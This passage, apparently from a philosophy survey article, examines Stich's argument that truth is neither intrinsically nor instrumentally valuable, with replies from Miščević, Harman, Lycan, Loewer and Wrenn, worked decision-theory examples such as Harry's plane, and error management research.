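Miščević says that what people want in general is a "positive correlation" between their sentences and the world, and that different functions pairing sentences with conditions are only different ways of getting it. Taken literally, this goal is much too easy to reach, because if any function will do, we can pair each of a person's beliefs with some condition that holds, making everyone right about everything. Miščević deals with this by describing an "Impartial Inquirer," who starts with a set of sentences and looks for whichever meanings make the most of them true. If his formulas fail as physics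 but come out true when he reads them as claims about nineteenth-century German opera, he should be delighted. An ordinary inquirer chooses her subject first. If she hears that she has just received a million dollars, it doesn't comfort her that the sentence would be true if "dollars" meant "punches."

Stich might reply that her question is also a brain state, so it too has meaning only under some function. But if we reinterpret her question along with her belief, the two still match. Under our function, she wants to know whether Thales drank H2O, and a true belief answers her question. Under the rival function, she wants to know whether he drank H2O or XYZ, and a true* belief answers that. The rival function gives her a reason to prefer true* beliefs only if we apply it to her beliefs but not to her questions, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that.

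I think this defeats the argument from rival functions, but it does not establish that truth is valuable for its own sake. Miščević's slogan conflates wanting something to be so with wanting to know whether it is so. The man who crosses a bridge on his way home wants the bridge to be sound. He also wants a true belief about it, but perhaps only so that he will not fall into the river. Miščević himself says that we want true beliefs in general because they guide our actions, much as a tourist wants an accurate map. Someone who is simply curious about the age of the universe is a clearer case of valuing truth for its own sake. Stich's argument gives her no reason to lose interest, but Miščević doesn't give incurious people a reason to become interested either.

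In a later paper, *Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition* (1995), Miščević adds that thinkers do not choose which interpreted language they think in, so no one can blame them for failing to compare the alternatives. This is a fair answer to the charge that ordinary people are too attached to tradition. It would not help someone who had to choose between two of the Genie's offers, but the reply about questions and answers is enough for that person.

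### Desires that come true

Gilbert Harman, another critic of Stich's book, thought the argument could easily be turned against caring whether our desires come true, but he left the details to the reader. Stich says he worried about this objection for a long time while writing the book and has never managed to work out the details.

It seems easy to make a parallel argument about desires. A desire is a brain state, and an interpretation function pairs it with the condition that would satisfy it. A thirsty woman's desire for water comes true if she gets H2O. Under a different function, it comes true* if she gets H2O or XYZ. We inherited our function for desires in the same way as our function for beliefs, so there should be nothing special about getting what we want rather than what we want*. Nearly everyone would reject this conclusion, so something must be wrong with the reasoning.

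Stich answers that his Genie would change our desires to fit the world, which few people would find tempting. He is right, because we usually want to change our beliefs to fit the world but change the world to fit our desires. A mother who wants her sick son to recover does not want the Genie to remove that desire, and she would feel the same if there were only one possible interpretation function. Since the offer is unattractive for a reason unrelated to rival functions, Stich has explained why we would turn this Genie away, but not why his argument works for beliefs and fails for desires.

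The natural explanation of why the argument fails for desires is that the mother cares about her son. It makes no difference to her that some function would link her desire to another child. Miščević gives the same explanation of why we care about the truth of our beliefs, and Stich cannot easily accept it for desires and reject it for beliefs.

### Minds that our function cannot interpret

Stich also argues, without relying on the comparison between truth and true*, that our interpretation function works only on minds fairly like our own. If the parts of a creature's mental states lack the right sort of causal connection to things in the world, the function does not link them to anything. It also gives no result if the creature combines those parts in ways too unlike the ways we build thoughts. Such states have no truth conditions, so they are neither true nor false.

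Suppose the Genie offers us a mind of this kind. It would help us cure diseases and get along with our neighbors far better than our present minds do, but it would contain no true beliefs. Someone who values true belief has a reason to refuse. Stich concludes that valuing truth is "a very conservative thing to do," because it ties us to minds much like the ones we already have.

Such a mind may not be possible. If its states led us to the right medicine for each disease, that would be some evidence of which disease each state stood for, and we might be able to interpret the mind after all. We would probably say of its owner, as Miščević said of the Martians, that he had found out the truth in an unfamiliar way. Stich could reply that this stretches our function beyond what our intuitions allow. But he also thinks those intuitions are an accident of history, so he would have little reason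 to object to going beyond them.

Even if we grant that the mind would have no true beliefs, the argument shows only that a person who values truth would lose something by accepting the Genie's offer. The same is true of most things that people value for their own sake. A person who values friendship would lose something by becoming a very contented creature that could not have friends, and this is no reason to think that friendship has no value. A person who values truth also doesn't have to value it above everything else. She could regret losing her true beliefs and still accept the offer for the sake of the cures.

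In his main reply to Stich, Harman distinguishes two notions of truth. *Transcendent* truth, the kind Stich describes, applies to anybody's mental states through an interpretation function. *Immanent* truth applies only to sentences in one's own language of thought, the system of mental symbols in which, on this theory, a person thinks. For me, the belief that snow is white is immanently true if snow is white. I don't need a theory of how my brain is connected to snow to understand this, so Harman thinks that caring about immanent truth escapes Stich's argument.

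Stich answers that immanent truth is even more limiting. A scientist believes that hydrogen has a valence of +1, meaning roughly that each of its atoms can form one chemical bond. A schoolboy who has no concept of valence cannot say what would make this belief immanently true. Suppose the Genie offers him many new scientific concepts, along with beliefs that leading scientists share. If the boy values immanent truth, Stich says, he will answer "No thanks," because none of the new beliefs could be immanently true. Stich calls people who value transcendent truth "epistemic conservatives" and those who value immanent truth "epistemic reactionaries."

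The boy's refusal does not follow from what he values. The new beliefs would neither add to nor reduce his stock of immanently true ones, so he should be indifferent to them unless he cares what *share* of his beliefs are immanently true. Once he has learned what valence is, he can ask whether hydrogen has a valence of +1 just as he asks whether snow is white. But Stich has found a gap in Harman's reply. We want to learn things that we cannot yet put into words, and a notion of truth that covers only our present concepts cannot explain that desire. The boy needs a more general wish, such as that whatever he comes to believe about hydrogen should be so. Harman's notion does explain why someone who has the concept of water but has never heard of interpretation functions can care whether Thales drank any water.

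### Driving on the right

William Lycan, who also commented on the book, conceded much more. He agreed that truth is "of dubious philosophical interest" once we compare it with its close relatives, but he thought we should keep it for the same reason that Americans should keep driving on the right. Either side of the road would work, as long as everyone in the country uses the same one. Lycan thought that we rely on truth when we communicate, so switching to something else would be pointless and take a lot of effort.

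Stich doubted that we make much use of the notion of truth in communicating. He also thought the comparison with driving was misleading. Drivers can only keep to the left or the right, and a country that wants to switch has to do it all at once, as Sweden did. But there are a great many possible interpretation functions, and we might move to a better one by a series of small changes.

We do make small changes of this kind. English speakers once used "fish" to cover whales, and most now do not. Nobody had to reorganize the rest of the language. But this was a change in what a word stands for, and people wanted true beliefs about fish before and after. The example therefore supports Stich's claim that we can easily alter our interpretation function, but also his critics' claim that altering it does not give us a new goal. Even if Lycan's defense succeeded, it would not show that truth has any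 more value for its own sake than driving on the right does.

### The world's real divisions

Another way to resist Stich is to deny that all the interpretation functions are equally good. Sass, in *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance*, describes the metaphysical idea that would support this denial. David Lewis held that we can rank properties by how *natural* they are. The most natural ones account for real similarities between things, appear in the laws of nature, and have a privileged role in settling what our words mean. Theodore Sider develops the idea by saying that the world has an objective structure, or "joints," and that good beliefs capture this structure as well as being true.

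Sass's example compares helium with an invented category called hydrium. Something is hydrium if it is hydrogen on or before January 1, 2016, or helium after that date. If we say today that an atom of helium is hydrium, we are right, but we seem to describe the world less well than if we called it helium. The category "H2O or XYZ" is similar. All samples of H2O have the same chemical makeup, whereas a sample of H2O and a sample of XYZ would share only their appearance and taste. A follower of Lewis could therefore say that our function is better than the rival in Stich's example, whatever the history of our intuitions.

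This is a good reply to rivals that lump unrelated things together, but many rivals do not. Jonah and Samues were both men, so neither is a more natural candidate for the person we should be talking about. Stich could also point out that his complaint was about the relation that connects my brain to H2O, which may be a patchwork even if H2O is a natural kind.

Stich could also ask why we should care about naturalness. One answer is that natural categories help us predict things, since what we learn from one sample of H2O will usually hold of the next. But that makes them useful, not valuable for their own sake. Sider's answer is that natural beliefs are better in a way that does not derive from any other value. People who already share this view will be satisfied with that answer, but Stich would add naturalness to the things he does not expect most people to value for their own sake.

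Sider's view also challenges the idea that truth is all that matters in a belief. Sass compares the belief that an emerald is green with the belief that it is green or a penguin. Both are true, but the first seems better. Sider would call it more natural, while Sass calls it more *significant*. Sass argues that significance gets its value from the value of truth, so truth can remain the only basic value.

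### Truth as the basic epistemic value

Sass defends veritism, the view that true belief is the only basic epistemic value. A value is basic if it does not derive from any other value. Veritists can agree that knowledge and justification are also valuable, so long as that value derives from truth.

Their main argument is that truth explains the other values better than they explain truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*, if truth is basic, then justified beliefs are valuable because they tend to be true. Simple theories may be valuable for the same reason, since they posit fewer things they could be wrong about. It is harder to explain the value of truth by starting from knowledge, because a lucky true guess seems better than a baseless false belief, although neither is knowledge. Sass adds that a theory with one basic value is simpler and more unified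 than one with several.

Veritists cannot settle the matter by defining "epistemic" to mean "concerned with truth." Carter, in *The Epistemic Point of View*, points out that people who recognize several basic values would reject this definition. He prefers Alston's approach, which is to ask what human thinking is for. Alston answered that its main function is to give us true beliefs, and not false ones, about matters that interest us. Carter himself thinks truth is one epistemic goal among others.

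Much of the work on veritism in the 2020s is about whether truth is the only value of this kind. In *On Some Arguments for Epistemic Value Pluralism*, Perrine (2020) finds Jonathan Kvanvig's and Michael DePaul's arguments for other such values unconvincing. In *A Puzzle about Epistemic Value and Steps Towards a Solution*, he shows that several plausible principles about the value of true and false beliefs contradict one another. He resolves this by accepting that even a false belief sometimes has epistemic value. A philosopher can take either side in these disputes without answering Stich's question of why anyone should care about truth.

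Some of the best-known defenders of truth deliberately set aside the question of whether it is valuable for its own sake. Ernest Sosa compares epistemology to the evaluation of coffee. Experts can agree about what makes a good cup, and even people who hate coffee can learn to recognize one, without anyone showing that coffee is really valuable. Sosa holds that truth is a fundamental value within epistemology in this sense, but writes "who knows?" about whether it is valuable absolutely. Duncan Pritchard likewise says that truth is what we should care about "from a purely epistemic point of view," and that this is consistent with its having no value at all. Stich could accept all of this and still not value truth for its own sake.

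Perrine thinks this makes the position of Sosa and Pritchard too weak, and his argument is inspired by Stich. Sosa believes that *apt* belief, roughly belief that is true because of the believer's skill, is a fundamental epistemic value along with true belief. Suppose he is right. We can still invent an "epistemic*" point of view, on which true belief is the only fundamental value, and an "epistemic**" point of view, on which justified belief is. We can all agree about what is valuable from each of these points of view, but if epistemic value is not a kind of real value, we have no basis for choosing between them. Saying that truth is the goal of inquiry does not help, because there could also be an activity called inquiry* with a different goal. We might say that we are already used to the epistemic point of view, but other people might not be, and bolder people might want to try a new one.

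Perrine avoids this problem by holding that epistemic value is a kind of value in the ordinary sense. If true beliefs have it, then it is appropriate to care about them for their own sake, and anyone who doesn't is making a mistake. Unlike Sosa's view, this conflicts directly with Stich's. But Perrine assumes that some things are valuable for their own sake, whether or not anyone wants them, and he uses the claim that true beliefs are among them only as an illustration. Stich was predicting what people will value after reflection. Perrine could accept the prediction and say that those people are wrong, but he would then need to explain what they have missed.

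Michael Lynch argues that caring about truth for its own sake is part of intellectual integrity, which is in turn part of a flourishing life. Someone who wants to have intellectual integrity therefore has a reason to care about truth beyond what any particular true belief can do for her. This argument will not persuade a person who has no interest in intellectual integrity, unless Lynch is right that her life would be worse without it.

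Allan Hazlett's view is closer to Stich's. He thinks the rule of believing what the evidence supports binds us only because we have adopted it, like a club's rule against eating peas with a spoon. Critics object that a club can vote to change its rules, whereas we cannot simply decide to stop believing what the evidence supports. That difference is real, but Stich's Genie could remove it by giving us minds that followed some other rule. We would still have to decide whether to let him do so.

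## Whether true beliefs are the most useful ones to have

A person who doesn't value truth for its own sake may still want true beliefs because they help her get other things. Stich accepts that acting on a true belief often gets people what they want, but he doubts that having true beliefs is the best way to get it. His main example is a man who would have lived longer if one of his beliefs had been false.

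### Harry's plane

Harry has a morning flight that leaves at either eight or nine. It actually leaves at eight, and it is going to crash. If Harry believes that it leaves at eight, he will catch it and die. If he believes that it leaves at nine, he will arrive too late, hear about the crash and be thankful for his mistake. (These times come from Loewer (1993), who retells Stich's story in *The Value of Truth* in order to answer it.)

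The story shows that a true belief can be worse for someone than a false one, but Stich draws a larger conclusion. Anyone who thinks truth is the most useful property a belief can have must show that true beliefs do better than true* ones, whichever rival interpretation function we choose. It is easy to invent a rival that does better for Harry, such as the one Loewer calls true%. The belief that the plane leaves at nine is true% if it leaves at eight, the belief that it leaves at eight is true% if it leaves at nine, and any other belief is true% whenever it is true. If Harry had only true% beliefs, he would be wrong about his departure time but right about everything else, and he would still be alive. Stich concluded that it would be hard to show that believing the truth is "generally or (even occasionally!) instrumentally optimal," that is, the best means to our goals. He was more confident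 in his 1991 précis, where he wrote that "we would surely be better off" with a few more beliefs of some such kind and a few fewer true ones.

Labinaz objects that the false belief saves Harry only by accident, and that Stich describes no reliable way to arrive at such lucky beliefs. Loewer makes a similar point by comparing beliefs to gambles, since he judges instrumental value by likely results rather than actual ones. Suppose you win $1,000 if a card drawn from a full deck is not an ace, and lose $1,000 if it is. This bet gains $846 on average, and the opposite bet loses the same amount. If an ace comes up, the opposite bet would have won, but it was still a bad bet. Similarly, a car has instrumental value even though a few journeys end in a crash, and so does Harry's true belief.

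True beliefs can do harm in much more ordinary ways. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024), a person thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to him in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so he plans to stay in. Then he learns that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so he goes out, but it is windy and he gets 6 instead of 8. He learned something true and reasoned well from it, but it left him worse off. He was still right to want the information, because if he finds out whether it is raining before he decides, he can expect 10 two-thirds of the time and 8 otherwise. That averages 9.33, which is more than the 8 he would get by staying in without finding out.

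### What it is worth to learn the truth

Loewer's reply to Stich relies on a theorem about the value of information. People usually credit it to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, but Pettigrew points out that Janina Hosiasson had already proved it in 1931. The theorem applies to someone who follows Bayesian decision theory. Her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, she revises them by Bayes' theorem when she gets new evidence, and she chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she can learn, for free, which of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true. The theorem implies that learning this before she decides never lowers her expected payoff, and raises it if there is some chance that the answer will change her choice.

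Loewer's first example is an abstract choice between two acts. To make it concrete, suppose a farmer must plant either wheat or rice without knowing whether the year will be dry or wet.

| | Dry year (probability 0.6) | Wet year (probability 0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant wheat | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Plant rice | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |

If she has to decide now, she will plant wheat and expect 6. If she can first learn whether the year will be dry or wet, she will plant the right crop either way and expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Learning the truth is therefore worth 3.2 to her. If she instead uses a policy that always gives her the false belief, she will plant rice in dry years and wheat in wet ones and get nothing, which is 6 less than she could expect without the policy.

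Nobody could knowingly follow the opposite policy. If the farmer knew that her method always gave the wrong answer, she would reverse the answer. Loewer therefore imagines that she chooses a policy, forgets her choice, and takes her resulting beliefs to be true, which Stich's Genie could arrange.

Many true* beliefs are also true, so most rival policies would do less damage than this one. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance, whatever the weather, that the true* belief about it is also the true belief. The farmer can then expect 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.28, so the policy is worth 2.28 to her. That is still less than 3.2, and the two policies are equally good only if she is certain they will give her the same belief. Loewer adds that talk of interpretation functions should not confuse us here, because he is comparing what happens when the farmer has one belief or the other and acts on it in the usual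 way. If we changed what her beliefs meant without changing what she planted, her harvest would be the same.

Harry has to leave home at seven if his plane is at eight, but would prefer to leave at eight if it is at nine. His problem is harder because he can learn the departure time without learning whether the plane will crash.

| Harry leaves home at | Eight o'clock plane, crashes (0.01) | Eight o'clock plane, lands safely (0.49) | Nine o'clock plane (0.50) | Expected payoff |
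|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Eight | 8 | 8 | 11 | 9.5 |

If Harry does not find out the time, he will leave at seven, with an expected value of 9.9. If he finds out that his plane leaves at eight, the chance of a crash is 0.01 out of 0.50, or 2 percent. Leaving at seven is then worth 9.8 and leaving at eight is worth 8, so he leaves at seven. If he finds out that the plane leaves at nine, he leaves at eight and gets 11. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected value of finding out first is 10.4, which is 0.5 more than if he does not find out.

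With true% beliefs, Harry would miss every eight o'clock plane and get 8, and he would arrive an hour early for every nine o'clock plane and get 10. His average would be 9.0, 1.4 less than if he learned the truth and 0.9 less than if he learned nothing. (Loewer prints 8.9 and a loss of 1.5 because he gives the loss for a nine o'clock plane as 1.2, but it should be 11 − 10 = 1. The slip does not affect his argument.) Ignorance would not have saved Harry either, since on these figures he would have left at seven anyway.

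The argument works just as well with more realistic numbers. Dying may seem far more than five times as bad for Harry as missing a plane, but the real chance of a crash is also much lower than 2 percent. If the chance of a crash were one in a million, Harry would still do better to catch the plane unless dying were at least a million times as bad for him as missing it.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* briefly explains why information helps. Without it, Harry has to choose one time to leave home for both possible departure times, so his best expected payoff is the higher of two averages, 9.9 and 9.5. If he will learn the departure time before choosing, he can do whatever is best in each case, so his expected payoff is the average of the two best results, 9.8 and 11. That average can never be lower than the best average he could get from a single choice for both cases.

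### Limits of the proof

Loewer admits he has not shown that truth in general is useful. His argument applies only to beliefs on which some decision depends, so it gives the farmer no reason to learn the dates of ancient battles. Other considerations can also outweigh the value of learning. If a reliable forecast costs her more than 3.2, she should plant without it, and if someone offers her 10 to adopt the policy that gives her opposite beliefs, she should accept.

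The proof also assumes that learning something does not change the payoffs. Schwarz describes a person who would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but only if she does not know who the villain is. She is right not to find out, even though she can do so for free. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that the theorem can also fail for people whose beliefs are too vague to represent with exact probabilities.

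A case that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Timothy Williamson is more troubling because true information always does harm in it. Suppose a pointer is equally likely to be at any of four positions around a dial, numbered 1 to 4. A quick glance only lets a woman narrow its position down to the actual one and the two next to it. She can bet that the number is odd, bet that it is even, or not bet. A winning bet gains 4 and a losing one loses 6, so without looking she would not bet. If the pointer is at 1, her glance tells her that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses 6. She loses in the same way wherever the pointer is.

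Labinaz could not call this an accident. But the woman has overlooked that a glance gives her "4, 1 or 2" only when the pointer is at 1. If she knew this about her eyesight, she could work out exactly where the pointer was and win every time. The theorem does not apply to her because the things she might learn overlap, whereas Harry's plane leaves at either eight or nine, not both. Her case shows that learning part of the truth can be reliably worse than learning nothing, which is a real problem for anyone who recommends true beliefs one at a time. It does not show that false beliefs would serve her better in the long run than a fuller understanding of her situation.

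A more serious limit is that the calculations use the person's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose Harry thinks, correctly, that there is only a 30 percent chance that his plane is the eight o'clock one. If he does not check, he will leave home at eight, and his expected payoff is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 11 = 10.1. He still puts the chance that an eight o'clock plane will crash at 2 percent, so he expects 10.64 if he checks. But if the actual chance of a crash is 50 percent, catching the eight o'clock plane is worth only 5, and the expected payoff from checking is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 11 = 9.2. It is therefore rational for Harry to check, even though he would be better off not checking.

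Loewer replies that we have plenty of evidence that people are not usually in this position. Those who look at accurate timetables catch more trains, and doctors who run tests before treating patients get better results. Our probabilities also do not need to be perfect. If the actual chance of a crash were 4 percent instead of 2, checking would still gain Harry 0.48, compared with the 0.54 he expects. Loewer thinks natural selection has given us fairly good ways of forming beliefs, although it could also favor some useful errors. His examples are persuasive for trains and medicine, where people can see how their decisions turn out. They are weaker evidence about beliefs whose effects are hard to trace, such as a person's opinion of her own talents.

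Stich also thought it unlikely that truth would be very useful if it depends on a messy collection of causal links between brains and the world. Loewer replies that money is not a natural kind either, and what counts as money depends on people's attitudes, but nobody concludes that money is useless.

### Beliefs that lead to the best outcome

Even when Harry's probabilities are right, true beliefs are not the most useful ones he could have. Loewer calls a belief about the departure time true! if acting on it would lead to the best result for Harry. With true! beliefs, he would miss the doomed plane, catch the safe eight o'clock one, and arrive just in time for the nine o'clock one. He could expect 0.01 × 8 + 0.49 × 10 + 0.50 × 11 = 10.48, slightly more than the 10.4 he could expect with true beliefs.

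However, Harry cannot aim at true! beliefs separately. If he can only look up the departure time, the best he can do is believe the timetable, which gives him a 99 percent chance of forming a belief that is both true! and true. To do any better, he needs information about the crash. If he could find out whether he is on an eight o'clock plane that will land safely, he would leave home at seven if he is and at eight if he isn't, and his expected value would be 10.48. Having true! beliefs about when the plane leaves is therefore only as good as having true beliefs about a better question.

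This is a good answer for someone deciding how to investigate the world. It is less convincing as advice about the Genie, who may know which planes will crash and could give Harry the belief that saves him without telling him why. If the Genie offered a choice, a person who cared only about results should take true! beliefs over true ones. Stich is therefore right that truth is not the most useful property a belief could have. But he wanted to know how people could reason better, and for that he needs an alternative to truth that they could use.

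Lycan had already raised this problem. He described an alternative to truth called "gruth" and agreed that it would be more adaptive. But he said it was "not a viable design option," because people's lives vary too much and too unpredictably for natural selection to have built minds that aim at it. Stich accepted this about gruth but still suspected that our minds are more flexible than Lycan thought and much less likely to produce true beliefs. He called this "a brutely empirical question" on which neither of them had much evidence.

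### Whether truth is what makes true beliefs useful

Loewer claims that when a true* belief helps someone, it does so only because it is also true. Wrenn (2010) argues in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* that true beliefs may themselves be useful only because they tend to have some other property. He does not deny that true beliefs are often useful, only that they are useful because they are true.

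He criticizes an argument that he finds, in one version or another, in Goldman, Hilary Kornblith, Paul Horwich and Michael Lynch. The argument begins with beliefs about the means to our ends. If you correctly believe that taking aspirin will cure your headache, and you take it, your headache will go away. Other beliefs matter because we reason from them to beliefs about means. You might infer that aspirin will help from beliefs about what kind of headache you have and what aspirin does, and if those beliefs are true and your reasoning is sound, your conclusion will be true. Almost any belief could be a premise in such reasoning, so it seems useful for all our beliefs to be true.

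Wrenn first points out that people sometimes fail at what they set out to do. If a prankster has filled the aspirin bottle with sugar pills, you can act on your true belief about aspirin and still have a headache. A darts player may be right that the crowd will cheer if she hits the bull's-eye, but she may miss. People also sometimes reason badly and draw false conclusions from true premises. A defender of the argument can reply that true beliefs *usually* lead to success. Wrenn's main objection is that this would be only a correlation, and a property is instrumentally valuable only if it helps cause success.

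He illustrates this with two brands of hammer, one blue and sturdy, the other yellow and fragile. The blue hammers are better at driving nails, but not because they are blue. To see how we could tell, suppose that the colors and materials are sometimes mixed, and that sturdy hammers drive in a nail 90 percent of the time and fragile ones 30 percent.

| | Sturdy | Fragile | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
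| Blue | 40 hammers | 10 hammers | 78% |
| Yellow | 10 hammers | 40 hammers | 42% |

Blue hammers do much better overall. But once we know that a hammer is sturdy, its chance of success is 90 percent whatever its color. One property *screens off* another from a result if, once we know that something has the first property, learning that it also has the second doesn't change the probability of the result. Sturdiness screens off blueness from driving nails. Wrenn also gives a test that does not use statistics. If a sturdy blue hammer has driven in a nail, we can ask whether an equally sturdy hammer of another color would have done so in its place. It would have, so the hammer's color did not matter.

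Wrenn thinks something similar holds for truth. He calls a belief about how to get a result *helpful* if you would get that result by acting on the belief. If your aspirin bottle contains sugar, the belief that aspirin will cure your headache is true but not helpful. A false belief can be helpful if you make a lucky mistake in acting on it. For example, a darts player who wrongly thinks the crowd will cheer if she hits the 20 might aim at it, hit the bull's-eye by mistake, and get her cheer. Wrenn counts other beliefs as helpful if we would reach helpful conclusions by reasoning from them. He argues that under some interpretation function, exactly the helpful beliefs come out "true," so helpfulness is a property like Stich's true*.

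Acting on a helpful belief about means guarantees success, whether or not the belief is true. When a true belief brings success, you would still have succeeded if the belief had been helpful but false. Helpfulness therefore screens off truth from success by both tests, and Wrenn concludes that truth is not instrumentally valuable. In 2010 he left open whether truth is valuable for its own sake. In a later paper, *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, he argues that it probably isn't, and that if it is, it is the least valuable of all the things that are.

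Wrenn's conclusion does not depend on Stich's claim that other kinds of belief would serve us better. He thinks that claim does little to show that truth isn't useful, since a moped can be a good way to get to work even if there are faster ways. For the same reason, he is not persuaded by the objection that we can pursue helpful beliefs only by pursuing true ones. He is not sure the objection is right, but even if it is, it would make truth a good sign of a useful belief. If blue paint were a good sign of a useful hammer, someone shopping for a hammer would have a reason to choose a blue one, even though the color would not make it more useful.

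Another objection is that truth might be useful in the way hammers are useful to someone with a box of nails, since they make the nails worth having without changing them. Wrenn answers that an outside circumstance must also make a difference to the result, and that helpfulness would still screen it off. He also thinks he need not say which interpretation function picks out the helpful beliefs, since his argument requires only that such a class of beliefs exists.

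Wrenn has more trouble answering the objection that helpfulness is an artificial property, and that we could use properties like it to show that almost nothing causes anything. He replies that truth is no less artificial, because our own interpretation function is a mixture of very different links between brains and the world. But helpfulness is a problem because its definition includes success. We can call a hammer *ready* if it would drive in the nail when you used it. A ready hammer is certain to succeed whether or not it is sturdy, and a fragile hammer can be ready if it will hold together for one more nail. By Wrenn's tests, readiness screens off sturdiness, so sturdiness is no more useful than blue paint. But his own example assumes that sturdiness is useful, so something must be wrong with the tests.

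The comparison with our own interpretation function does not help him. In a footnote, Wrenn shows how to construct a function for any class of beliefs, by pairing every belief in the class with "1 + 1 = 2" and every other belief with "1 + 1 = 3." This would work even for the class of beliefs that someone first held on a Tuesday, so being able to define a property this way is no evidence that it is as genuine as truth.

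A light switch illustrates the mistake. Once current is flowing through a lamp, the lamp will light however the current got there, so the current screens off the switch. We still have a good reason to use the switch, because it makes the current flow. A belief's truth may contribute to its helpfulness in the same way. If there is aspirin in the bottle, your belief that aspirin will cure your headache is helpful because aspirin will in fact cure it.

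Auf der Straße (2013), in *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't*, gives a simpler reason to doubt that truth explains success. Suppose that certain green pills make people immortal, and that someone who believes this takes one and becomes immortal. The fact that the pills work explains her success, and we do not need to add that her belief was true. He holds that truth is not a genuine property, and that we have the word "true" mainly because it lets us make general statements, such as that everything in some theory is true. His explanation of her success seems right when we consider only her. But the pills would have worked for her neighbor too, so to explain why she became immortal and he did not, we also need to say that she believed they worked and he didn't.

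The obvious thing she has in common with the traveler who read the timetable and the farmer who knew it would be a dry year is that they all had true beliefs about what they were doing. In *Practical success and the nature of truth*, Wrenn (2011) denies that this explains anything, even when success is systematic. He argues against Philip Kitcher, who thinks that a theory of truth as correspondence to the world can explain why some patterns of action keep succeeding. Their dispute doesn't affect the farmer's decision. Whether we credit the truth of her belief or the weather, she can still expect 3.2 more if she learns what the weather will be before she plants.

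## Evidence on whether useful beliefs are accurate

Loewer proved that someone who reasons carefully can expect to gain from learning the truth before making a decision. Natural selection might still have given us beliefs that are useful without being accurate. Lycan guessed that selection could do little better than give us methods that tend to produce true beliefs. Stich doubted this, but in 1991 neither had much evidence.

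There is more evidence now, but most of it is about what helps animals leave descendants. Epistemic pragmatism is about what helps people get the things they value for their own sake, which may be quite different, as it is for anyone who uses contraception. Research on wellbeing is more relevant because most people value happiness, though rarely above everything else.

### Alarms that are usually wrong

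Suppose a smoke alarm that misses a fire does 99 times as much harm as one that gives a false alarm. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and the chance of a fire is p, sounding the alarm does 1 − p units of harm on average and staying silent does 99p. The alarm should therefore sound whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 percent. Imagine 1,000 evenings on which someone burns the toast and the chance of a real fire is 2 percent. An alarm that sounds every time gives 980 false alarms, which do 980 units of harm. An alarm that never sounds misses 20 fires, which do 1,980 units. The first alarm is better because it does about half as much harm, even though it is wrong 98 percent of the time.

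Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, argue that natural selection has shaped human judgment in the same way, which they call error management. In one of their examples, sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and mistaking a snake for a stick is up to 50 times as harmful as the opposite mistake. If it is 50 times as harmful, a walker should jump back even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like the object ahead. They use the same reasoning to explain why men in laboratory studies rate a woman's sexual interest in them more highly than she does, since a missed chance to mate would have reduced ancestral men's reproductive success more than a rejection.

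However, the walker doesn't need a false belief to jump. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, point out that Haselton and Nettle don't separate belief from action, because they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true." Someone who knows that the chance of a fire is exactly 2 percent will leave the house every time the alarm sounds. Her belief is accurate even though her behavior strongly favors one kind of error, leaving when there is no fire. McKay and Efferson note that this follows from ordinary decision theory.

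An accurate belief also has an advantage over an exaggerated one because a person may have to make other decisions about the same fire. Suppose she can turn on sprinklers that would put the fire out but do 10 worth of damage if there were none. She should use them only if the chance of a fire is above 10/109, or about 9 percent. If she knows that the chance is 2 percent, she will go outside and leave the sprinklers off, but if she is convinced that the house is burning, she will turn them on and probably cause the damage needlessly.

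Beliefs themselves would be biased if something prevented people from having accurate beliefs or from acting on them properly. Suppose a person could act only on what she thought more likely than not. She would never leave the house because of a 2 percent chance of fire. If natural selection could not change this rule, it might instead make unlikely dangers seem probable. McKay and Efferson think error management theory needs some such constraint. They consider the possibility that the mind is largely a general-purpose system, so that getting better at one kind of judgment makes it worse at another. But many evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists of specialized parts, and if these work independently, selection could improve each one separately. McKay and Efferson suggest that the brain circuits needed for accurate beliefs might require too many resources, a constraint that fits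 this view better.

Hearing may be a case where we do have the bias. In experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, John Neuhoff and colleagues found that people hear sounds that get louder as approaching faster than matched sounds that get quieter. Haselton and Nettle's explanation is that it is better to be ready too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get ready early. But if our estimates have to be wrong, it is safer for them to be too early than too late.

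It is hard to show by experiment that people's beliefs are biased and not just their choices. McKay and Efferson discuss a computer game in which Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett asked people to predict whether the next place they searched would contain something such as fruit. Every correct guess earned the same amount, so differences in reward could not explain a preference for one answer. People guessed as if fruit came in clumps, although it was distributed as randomly as coin tosses. Their guesses suggest a false belief but don't prove one, because every way of guessing earns the same on average in a random series, and a player who knew the series was random had no reason to avoid guessing in streaks.

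People can also end up with inaccurate beliefs by reasoning well, because checking is sometimes not worth the risk. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, describes someone who must repeatedly choose between crossing grass that may hide a snake and making a long detour, and who learns about the snakes only by crossing. Suppose the real chance of a bite is 5 percent, but he begins by treating every possible chance as equally likely. He crosses safely four times and is bitten the fifth time. By Bayes' theorem, he should now put the chance of a bite at 2/7, or about 29 percent. If that is enough to make him prefer the detour, he will take it from then on and never discover his error. De Lara shows that a person following the best strategy switches from crossing to avoiding at most once, does so only after a bad outcome, and then overestimates the chance of a rare danger.

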